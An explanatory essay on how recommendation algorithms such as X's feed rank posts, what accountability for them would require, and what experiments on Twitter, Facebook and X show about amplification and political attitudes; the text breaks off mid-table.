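# Accountability in recommendation systems: user control, public values and regulation

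## How a recommendation system decides what people see

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger pool. Recommenders pick the posts in a Facebook or TikTok feed, the next video on YouTube and the lead stories in many news apps. They exist because the pools are too big for anyone to look through. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces a 2023 post in which Twitter, now X, said its software cut roughly 500 million posts a day down to a handful for each person.

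The companies that run recommendation systems decide how those systems choose what to show. Legislators, courts and researchers disagree about how accountable the companies should be for the results. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of a system users should be able to switch off or replace, and which parts outsiders should be able to inspect.

A typical recommendation system uses records of engagement, meaning user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. It predicts how likely a person is to take each of these actions on each item and puts the items with the best predictions at the top. When Twitter (now X) published its code in March 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. The code is therefore a reasonable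 guide to the general design, though other companies' settings may differ a great deal.

### From millions of posts to one feed

Running a large model over every post for every person would take too much computation, so a simpler search first gathers candidates. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code, two components supply candidates for the "For You" feed. One fetches recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other searches everyone else's posts, using a model that converts the person's past behaviour and each post into lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the person's. In the 2023 version, about 1,500 posts went on to the ranking stage, half of them from followed accounts, according to a guide to the code by the developer igorbrigadir. Simple rules also remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and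 anything that comes from a blocked account or contains a muted word. Posts dropped at this stage are never scored.

Next, X's model uses the record of what the person has liked, answered and shared to estimate the probability of 15 actions for each candidate post. Eleven of them suggest interest, such as a like, a reply, a follow or a long pause over the post. The other four suggest annoyance: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Both this step and the search for unfamiliar posts depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or other traits. The model learns from past engagement, rather than from a rule written by someone at the company, that a certain person enjoys cycling videos. This is why, as Narayanan pointed out, the code alone does not specify how posts will rank.

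The recommender then has to turn 15 probabilities into one number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

A ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build a recommender to maximise, and in this design it is the weighted sum. People at the company choose the weights in that sum. Engineers also use "weights" for the internal numbers that a model learns from data in training, but calling those numbers "parameters" avoids confusion.

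An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a person could see a friend's photo (A), a partisan attack (B) or a local news report (C), and the model has made the predictions in the first three columns.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
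| B: partisan attack | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| C: local news report | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

With equal weights, the order is A, B, C. If the company counts a reply as ten likes and a share as five, the attack scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.10, and the order becomes B, A, C. The company has changed only the weights, not the predictions. A much smaller change can also move the attack above the photo. With likes and shares both weighted at 1, this happens once a reply counts for more than about 1.17 likes.

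C is at a greater disadvantage than A. B, the attack, is predicted to get more likes, replies and shares than C, so no set of positive weights on those three predictions can rank C above B. Ranking C higher would require adding another term to the sum, such as a penalty for posts that annoy people or a measure of something other than engagement.

The last step is filtering and placing. X's model scores each candidate separately, so the scores don't account for several good candidates coming from the same author. A separate rule lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts. The software then sorts the candidates, keeps the top ones, and runs a second filter for deleted posts, spam, gore and similar content. Another module inserts the advertisements and is meant to keep them away from sensitive material.

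### What X has published

The 2023 release contained most of the ranking code but, according to igorbrigadir's list, omitted the data, the parameters, and everything from the advertising and safety systems. But New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) reported that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had found some ranking weights in an accompanying file. Taken at face value, they made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered worth 75.

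In January 2026 X published the code of a new system built around a model derived from Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to repeat the release every four weeks, PPC Land reported. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release would clarify much, partly because it left Grok's role in the ranking unclear. An update on 15 May added a small working model and the weighted-sum formula, but not the values of the weights.

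The numbers arrived on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Share | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
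| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. X added a note the next day to correct the many readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, the chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score at all.

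With X's weights for a like, a reply and an ordinary share, the three invented posts score 0.22 (A), 0.53 (B, the attack) and 0.20 (C), so the attack ranks first. Suppose the model also predicts a 0.0001 chance that the viewer will report the attack, a thousandth of the chance of a like. The penalty is only 0.023, and the attack stays first. For a viewer with an unusually high chance of reporting it, say 0.002, the penalty is 0.468 and the attack drops to last place.

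X states in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That describes what goes into the model. Plenty of hand-set rules remain around it, and Antipov's account of the August configuration includes several:

- Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75.
- Each further post by the same author gets half the multiplier of the one before, down to a floor of 0.25.
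- A boost for small accounts lifts some posts that are less than a day old, and have had few views, towards roughly the 15th or 16th place in the feed.

Platforms also change these rules. In July 2026, X changed its code to favour posts from people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

The filters involve similar choices. Clayton Bax read X's August code for *Excluded to reduce gameability*, an Onyx Digital Intelligence post on a personal blog, and found that the system for detecting coordinated reply spam does not run in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. Whatever the reasons for these exemptions, they are policy, and nobody outside the company could have known about them before X released the code.

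The release still omits important parts of the system. X published the code that trains and runs its model, but not the parameters of the model now in use. It supplies a much smaller demonstration model and synthetic data instead of the real engagement records. It also withholds the written instructions for the language model that looks for reply spam, saying that spammers would exploit them. Outsiders can therefore work out how the system turns a given set of predictions into a ranking, but they cannot produce the predictions for a real person, so they cannot explain why that person saw a particular post. Bax adds that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code matches what the company runs. X has also kept editing the code. SpaceXAI's GitHub page, which hosts it, shows an update on 10 September 2026, so some of the August numbers may already be out of date.

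### Why position matters

People start at the top of a feed and stop somewhere, so the order affects what they notice even when the posts stay the same. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 585 Reddit users in the United States. Participants saw screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, which let them separate the effect of a post's position from that of its content.

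When participants chose from a screenshot of ten posts, moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that they would pick it by about 40%. A post with a 30% chance of being picked at the top would fall to about 20%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and they did not rate the same post as less relevant, less trustworthy or less well made when it appeared lower down. The effect could well be larger in a live feed, where a post in fiftieth place may never reach the screen.

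A post's position can also affect later predictions. A post near the top gets more engagement, and engineers train the next version of the model partly on those records. Unless they correct for position, the model's predictions of what people like will partly reflect where posts appeared.

Exposure is what a person sees, or how many people see an item. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives an item compared with a baseline. The baseline has to be stated because a post can get more views than it would in one alternative feed but fewer than it would in another.

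### Defaults and other feeds

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It needs no predictions or weights, but it still has an objective of a kind, recency, and it favours accounts that post often.

A non-profiled feed is any feed whose selection and order do not depend on profiling. The Mozilla Foundation's *Building a more responsible recommending ecosystem* distinguishes personalisation that a platform drives, using data it has observed or inferred about someone, from personalisation that users drive themselves by following or subscribing. If the first kind is switched off, the platform could offer a chronological feed, the most popular items in a given place, or results based only on a search term. A feed of the most popular items does not use profiling, but it may still rank entirely by engagement, using everybody's engagement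 rather than the viewer's own. It might satisfy someone who dislikes being profiled but would do very little for someone who objects to engagement as a measure.

A default is the setting that applies until a person changes it. On X, the default is the For You feed. A platform can offer everyone a chronological feed while most people still see the profiled one because they never change the setting.

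### Who is affected

The ranking most obviously affects viewers, who spend their time on what it shows them and get much of their knowledge of events from it. Viewers also produce the data the system uses, and X uses one person's reactions to adjust what it recommends to others who behave similarly.

Creators, from newspapers to hobbyists, depend on the ranking to reach an audience, and some depend on it for income. The Mozilla Foundation observes that platforms generally tell people when they remove a post but not when they demote one, so a creator may see an audience shrink without learning why. Some safety labels on X limit a post's reach in this way. Followers can still see the post, but the recommender stops offering it to people who don't follow the account. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets some users check which labels it has applied to them. In a statement quoted in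 *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company said it wants people to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The tool gives totals for the past month and covers only accounts that post fairly regularly.

Advertisers pay for space between posts. They benefit when people stay longer, but it hurts them when their ads appear beside something repellent, which is why X's ad placement code tracks sensitive content.

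The ranking also affects people who never open the app. If the partisan attack in the example concerns a town councillor, its place in thousands of feeds can make the councillor lose an election, even if the councillor has no account. If the local news report is about unsafe drinking water and is ranked too low for people to see, residents who rely on those neighbours for news may not hear of it. People who don't use the app have no feed to adjust and are not the company's customers.

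## What moral and political accountability would require

If a partisan attack spreads through local feeds and the town councillor loses the election, the councillor may want the company to answer for its ranking. Whether the company must do so depends partly on what accountability is, and people use the word for many things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition.

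### Five questions

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a journalist or anyone else who can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation.

Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information, though some scholars think explanation and debate are enough. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen can only investigate and recommend, and they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the agency. Similarly, a researcher who finds a problem in a ranking and a regulator who can fine the company might together form a working forum.

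The definition gives five questions to ask about any arrangement that someone calls accountable. The table applies them to X's August 2026 publication of its ranking weights.

| Question | Part of Bovens's definition | Answer for X's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers? | The actor | X, as a company |
| To whom? | The forum | Anyone who reads the code, so nobody in particular |
| For what? | The conduct | The weights and many of the rules, but not the model's parameters |
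| On what information? | The explanation and the forum's questions | Whatever X chose to publish |
| With what consequence? | The consequences | None that a reader can impose, apart from criticising X or leaving it |

Bovens's own list is slightly different: who answers, to whom, about what, and why the actor feels obliged to answer. For recommendation systems, it helps to ask about information and consequences separately, because outsiders usually lack both the information and the power to impose consequences.

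Bovens had the public bodies of the European Union in mind. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, thinks the definition also works for companies and friends. Someone whose friend betrays a secret can demand an explanation and end the friendship if they don't get a good one. But Johnson objects to the requirement that actor and forum both believe the actor owes an explanation, because a president could then escape accountability by not believing they owed one.

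Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice that can be partly established. Suppose residents ask a factory which chemicals it releases into their water, and the factory refuses to answer because no law requires it to. Their demand may still help create the expectation that factories answer such questions. Companies that publish social responsibility reports also strengthen that expectation, even when the reports are evasive. X's release might be an early step of this kind.

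### Transparency, control, liability and good results

X's release made the company more transparent without making it much more accountable. When readers misunderstood the weight for reports, X corrected them, but it didn't have to, and the release gave readers no right to make X justify counting a reply as ten likes. A company can also be held accountable without being transparent to the public, for example when it explains itself to a regulator in confidence and pays a fine.

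User control is also different from accountability. Someone who switches from the For You feed to a chronological one gets different posts, but no explanation of why they were shown the earlier ones. Bovens makes the same distinction for governments. Orders, laws and budgets all control what an agency does, but they don't make it accountable unless it has to explain itself. Consulting people in advance doesn't make an actor accountable either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done, although one that expects hard questions may well behave better. User choice can't replace an explanation for the councillor, who has no feed to choose, though some advocates of user choice think that enough of it would make explanations unnecessary.

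Legal liability can also exist without accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe liable parties as those who compensate victims and accountable parties as those who step forward to answer for what they did. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if nobody shows it was at fault. If a legislature applied that rule to recommenders, a company could compensate every child hurt copying a dangerous stunt from a video without ever explaining why it recommended that video to children.

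A ranking can be good by luck. An owner who loves local journalism might put careful reporting at the top of everyone's feed, and the whole town might be better informed. The residents would still have no recourse if the owner lost interest. Bovens mentions a writer who would count public services as accountable if they are good, cheap and courteous. By that definition, it is very hard to establish whether anyone is accountable, because people disagree about what good service is.

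### Moral accountability and the search for someone to blame

Moral accountability is what people owe to those they have wronged or affected, and it presupposes someone others can fairly blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes moral responsibility as overlapping with accountability, liability and blameworthiness. Cooper and colleagues start from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. They add the philosopher Gary Watson's point that holding people responsible is also social, since people expect certain behaviour of each other and object when they don't get it. Combined with Bovens's definition, this implies that those at fault should nearly always be among the actors who must answer, and that those they harmed should nearly always have a place in the forum they answer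 to.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, argued that computers make it harder to find anyone at fault. She named four barriers to accountability, all of which apply to recommenders.

One difficulty is the problem of many hands. At a large platform, different people may build the model, set the weights and maintain the filters. Users supply the training data, and other users write the posts. Some software also comes from outside, as with X's model, which derives from one built by xAI. If the attack on the councillor spreads, each of these people can blame the others. Bovens found the same difficulty in government, where an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and listed four ways for a forum to handle it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member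 responsible, or judge each person by what that person contributed. The last method is the fairest, but outsiders can rarely use it. Treating the company as one actor seems more practical for a large platform, although a fine on the company may never affect the person who set the weight.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the "bug", an error that developers present as unavoidable. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for older software, because a model that predicts probabilities will certainly be wrong about some people. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that it is working as promised, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough. Somebody at a platform likewise decides how often its software may mistake a dangerous video for a harmless one.

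People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" for this reason, since it makes the software accountable rather than its developers and owners. They describe a variation in which a company blames the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A platform can similarly say that a feed only reflects what its user clicks on, which leaves out the people who decided how much a click should count.

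The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the products' effects. Some also invoke trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. The disclaimers don't remove anyone's moral responsibility, but they make it easier to ignore. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms that many people contribute to, so that the cost falls on whoever is best placed to prevent them instead of on the victims. That would help the victims, but as the stunt example shows, it wouldn't by itself get them an explanation.

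### Is there a responsibility gap?

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly make the people at fault hard to find. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to find. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
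2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour in ways that its maker and operator cannot predict.
3. So neither of them has enough control over what the machine does in a particular case.
4. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for it.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can perhaps prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. The system has to make errors in order to learn, so the manufacturer cannot promise to eliminate them. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the responsibility gap.

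Recommenders fit this description fairly well, since nobody at X decides that a certain person will see a certain post. But the argument concerns particular outputs, and many complaints about ranking concern general policies. X's staff, not its model, set the weights of 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. A company can test changes to such weights on a small group of users first. Unlike a manufacturer that has sold a lift, it also keeps running the system and can change it again. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift at all if it didn't properly advertise the dangers.

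Johnson would look for responsibility in the same place, since designers have the power to make algorithms and users (such as parole boards and platforms) have the power to use them. In a statement that Johnson cites, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, similarly holds that institutions are responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

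Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that such systems produce an abundance of responsibility, with numerous agents responsible for the same harm. This might help the councillor little more than having nobody responsible if the agents all blame one another and no forum can make any of them answer for the harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) instead divide the responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. This seems the most useful reply for recommenders, because it allows that Matthias may be right about culpability and wrong about the rest. Perhaps nobody is culpable for one bizarre recommendation, but the company can still owe the public an account of how it tries to prevent such recommendations.

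### Political accountability and acceptable reasons

Political accountability is what those who hold power over a public owe to it, whether or not anyone is to blame or has been harmed. The people of the councillor's town could ask why the company gives replies so much weight in deciding what they learn about local politics, even if every post about the councillor was true and everyone at the company meant well.

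In a representative democracy, this kind of accountability follows a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each answers to the one before. No such chain connects the public to a platform, since nobody elected the people who set the ranking weights, so the case for holding them accountable has to rest on the power they hold. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls it intermediary power, because platforms stand between people and shape how they deal with one another. Lazar argues that good results alone don't make such power legitimate, because it also matters who holds it and what procedures they follow in using it.

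Bovens gives three tests for an accountability arrangement, asking whether it strengthens popular control, curbs the abuse of power, and helps an organisation learn from its mistakes. An arrangement may pass one test and fail another. If elected politicians could order changes to a ranking, popular control would increase, but so would the danger that they would demote their critics.

This leaves open what would count as a good enough answer from the company. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank that uses software to refuse a loan. The bank explains how its system works and why it considers the system fair, but the applicant doesn't accept the explanation. If the bank's standards decide whether the explanation is good enough, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's standards decide, anyone with unusual views can veto a good system.

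Binns's solution comes from the political philosophy of public reason, which requires people who impose rules on others to justify them on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. This prevents the bank from appealing to a controversial doctrine and an applicant from demanding the return of an unfair advantage. Binns gives the example of a tenant whose religion used to make landlords favour them, and who loses that advantage when a fairer scoring system replaces the old one.

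This standard requires less explanation of a model's inner workings than one might expect. Binns points out that whether a search engine aims at popularity, authenticity or novelty may matter more than exactly how it achieves that aim. And if a company can say only that a neural network produced a decision, people may conclude that the company has failed to justify it.

For rankings, public reason seems better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. An owner who demotes a church's posts out of dislike for its beliefs has no acceptable justification. But one company might favour replies because conversation is valuable, and another might favour accuracy because voters need it. Reasonable people could accept either aim, but they would still have to settle which should take priority and who decides. Binns also allows that private companies may face looser standards than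 governments, but doesn't say exactly how much looser. That distinction is hard to apply to a platform with a billion users.

### Can engineers build accountability in?

Much of the hope for accountable recommenders rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Rankings embody human choices.
2. A company can record those choices and attribute them to the people who made them.
3. Once there is a record, people can contest the choices.

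If all three are true, the argument goes, engineers can design accountability into a recommender.

The claim that rankings embody human choices is hard to dispute after X's release. People chose the weights, the penalty for unfamiliar accounts and the exemption of government accounts from a spam check. The claim is weaker for the model's predictions, because people choose the data and the training method but not the individual probabilities it produces.

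Keeping records is also feasible. A company could log every change to a weight with the date, the person who approved it, the reason and any test results. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development, rather than one at the end, so that investigators can connect a harm to the stage that produced it. They regard tracing harms through borrowed models as "an addressable technical challenge". However, the person who approved a change may not be the one who pushed for it, and employees who know that outsiders will read the log may write down more respectable reasons than their real ones.

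The word "can" is the weak point in the premise about contesting. A record makes it possible to identify a choice and argue against it, but it doesn't give anyone the right to see the record, or require the company to reply or reconsider. The main objection is that, on Johnson's account, accountability is a practice among people, and software cannot take part as an actor because it cannot have obligations, respond to questioning or face consequences. A design can support the practice, as good bookkeeping supports an audit, but the practice has to exist outside the software.

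Contesting a choice also requires a standard to judge it by, and Johnson regards the lack of such standards as the most striking weakness of algorithmic accountability. After a bridge collapses, investigators can compare the failed beam with the norms for making beams, and the load with the norms for using bridges, but no comparable norm exists for how many likes a reply should be worth in a recommendation system.

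A defender of design could answer that people design institutions too. A company might build an appeals process along with its log, and a legislature might give outsiders access to both. That is a fair answer, but the claim is then no longer about what engineers can put into a recommender. It also raises a new problem, because a company that creates its own forum can usually abolish it. Still, the objection to design has limits, because even a powerful forum may be unable to find out why a weight changed if nobody recorded the reason.

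### Two hard cases

Suppose a viewer enjoys a local gossip feed and asks the recommender for more of it. Some of the posts falsely accuse a shopkeeper of selling stolen goods. The shopkeeper, who has no account on the platform, loses most of their customers.

Suppose a viewer has all the control over a feed that anyone could want, and is happy with it, but the feed spreads accusations against a shopkeeper. The viewer's approval answers only the complaints the viewer might have made. The shopkeeper still has a moral claim, most obviously against the people who wrote the posts, and perhaps against the company if it knew about the accusations or should have checked them. A log could show which weights and settings spread the posts, but the shopkeeper could not simply inspect it, because it would also contain other people's private reading habits. Reporting only the number of people who saw the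 accusations would protect readers' privacy and still show the scale of the harm.

Even then, the company's obligation to answer the shopkeeper would have to come from law or a widely shared norm, not from any feature of the recommender. Someone would also have to judge whether the shopkeeper had been wronged. If the accusations were true, the shopkeeper would lose just as much business but have a much weaker claim.

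Design can do more for a creator who suddenly loses most of their audience. Someone who makes cycling videos might see their typical audience fall from 40,000 to 2,000 in a week, with no message from the platform. The company may have attached a safety label by mistake, changed a weight or retrained its model, or viewers may have become bored with cycling. The creator cannot tell which happened, but the company could if it had kept the old settings and model and could run them on the same videos. It also knows who the creator is and how to contact them. X's test of a tool for checking safety labels covers only the first of these four explanations.

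The company's answer would then need to be acceptable as well as accurate. A spam rule that applies to everyone could justify the fall, but an executive's dislike of the creator could not. Not every loss calls for a remedy. If the earlier audience depended on an unfair boost, the creator is in the position of Binns's tenant. If retraining caused the fall, nobody may be to blame, but the company can still owe the creator a reason, and a correction if the new model has misclassified cycling videos as spam. To get that correction, the creator needs to reach someone with the authority to change the result. An appeal form that automatically returns a copy of the spam rule would provide information but no judgement or consequences.

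## How the ranking objective changes what people are exposed to

Changing the weights in a ranking changes the order of posts by simple arithmetic, but the effect on people is harder to measure because outsiders can't see the system's predictions and people also choose whom to follow. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by comparing ranked feeds with other feeds. They have repeatedly found that ranking affects what people see, but there is much less evidence that it affects what people think.

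### Amplification compared with what?

As a percentage of exposure under the baseline, an item's amplification is:

amplification = (exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1

A local news report might reach 1,000 people in a profiled feed, 2,000 in a chronological feed and 500 in a feed of the most popular posts. Its amplification in the profiled feed would be −50% relative to the chronological feed and +100% relative to the popular one. The newspaper could correctly cite the first figure to complain about the ranking, and the company could correctly cite the second to defend it.

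The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which makes sense where users can switch to one, as they can on X. But it isn't neutral, because it depends on whom people follow, and they are more likely to follow accounts that a recommender has shown them. The ranking therefore gradually changes the baseline too, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). If a recommender has led someone to follow a dozen partisan accounts, those accounts will fill both the ranked and the chronological feed, and comparing the two will miss that part of the recommender's influence.

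### Twitter's experiment on itself

When Twitter began ranking its home feed with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, as its baseline. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, which gave them data that outsiders have never had. This data let them count a tweet as seen only if at least half of it had stayed on someone's screen for half a second.

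"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Twitter's ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones, contrary to what many critics expected.

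When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no association between party and amplification. This is possible because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200:

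| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Party's amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 | Both reach the same 100 people | They reach two separate groups of 200 | 300% (from 100 to 400) |
| Party 2 | They reach two separate groups of 100 | Both reach the same 200 people | 0% (from 200 to 200) |

Every politician in the table has an amplification of 100%. A right-wing party could therefore benefit from the ranking even though its members individually did no better than their opponents.

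For American news outlets, the result depended on who rated their politics. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones, and the partisan right got slightly more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes, the partisan left stood out for its low amplification, at 10.5%.

The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking. People with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found in ranked feeds and passed on, so the groups were more alike than they would have been if isolated from each other. No one measured whether the extra exposure won the right-wing parties any support.

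### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) measured users' attitudes in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others on the usual ranked one. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research.

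*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Meta's platforms and, on Facebook, saw quite different posts. Posts from sources that shared their politics fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from moderate and mixed sources rose. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Whether the ranked feed was better therefore depends on which of these changes matters more.

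None of this had a significant effect on political knowledge, on issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy) or on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other). In a sister experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users who took part. Again, none of the eight attitude measures chosen in advance showed an effect.

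The dispute over the chronological-feed experiment concerns its baseline. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make unreliable news less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so much of it compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day.

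Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the same result as the rise of more than two-thirds, but measured against the chronological feed). A rough calculation suggests the emergency changes explain part of this gap but not all of it. If they had lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% for the whole experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. They began only in the sixth week, so the gap without them was probably between 22% and 41%. This assumes the two studies' measures are comparable, which is doubtful, since one counted news links from poorly rated outlets and the other counted all posts by users with at least two reports against them. There may also have been more election misinformation in those weeks, which would make the effect of the changes harder to estimate.

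The researchers may not have known how much the ranking was changing. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the team had not discussed the changes much, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their rankings the way scientists register their plans before an experiment, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its ranking just for the study. There is no evidence that Meta did this. Still, even a large randomised experiment can evaluate a ranking that users don't normally get.

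### What engagement ranking selects

Several earlier studies found that angry posts get more engagement, but this doesn't prove that ranking spreads anger, since people may follow angry accounts. To separate the effect of ranking from that of whom people follow, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

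The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or other out-group | +0.24 |
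| Reader's feelings about their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more hostile tweets than people's choice of accounts would explain. GPT-4, a language model, also rated the tweets and produced similar results. Milli and colleagues then compared the ranked feed with the tweets that participants said they wanted to see, and the ranked feed was angrier and more partisan than those too.

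The last two rows of the table report how readers felt just after reading a particular tweet, so we can't tell from them whether anyone felt differently a week later. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

A feed built to maximise engagement also gives less exposure to posts that get none. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, estimated that tweets without a single like had lost about 88% of their exposure. Part of this loss is circular, because a tweet that few people see has few chances to get a like.

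### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on attitudes so far, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They worked without X's cooperation by paying people to use a setting X already offered.

The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic For You feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological Following feed. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some people had to switch feeds and others kept theirs, so the study amounted to two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and one that switched it off for algorithmic-feed users.

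| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
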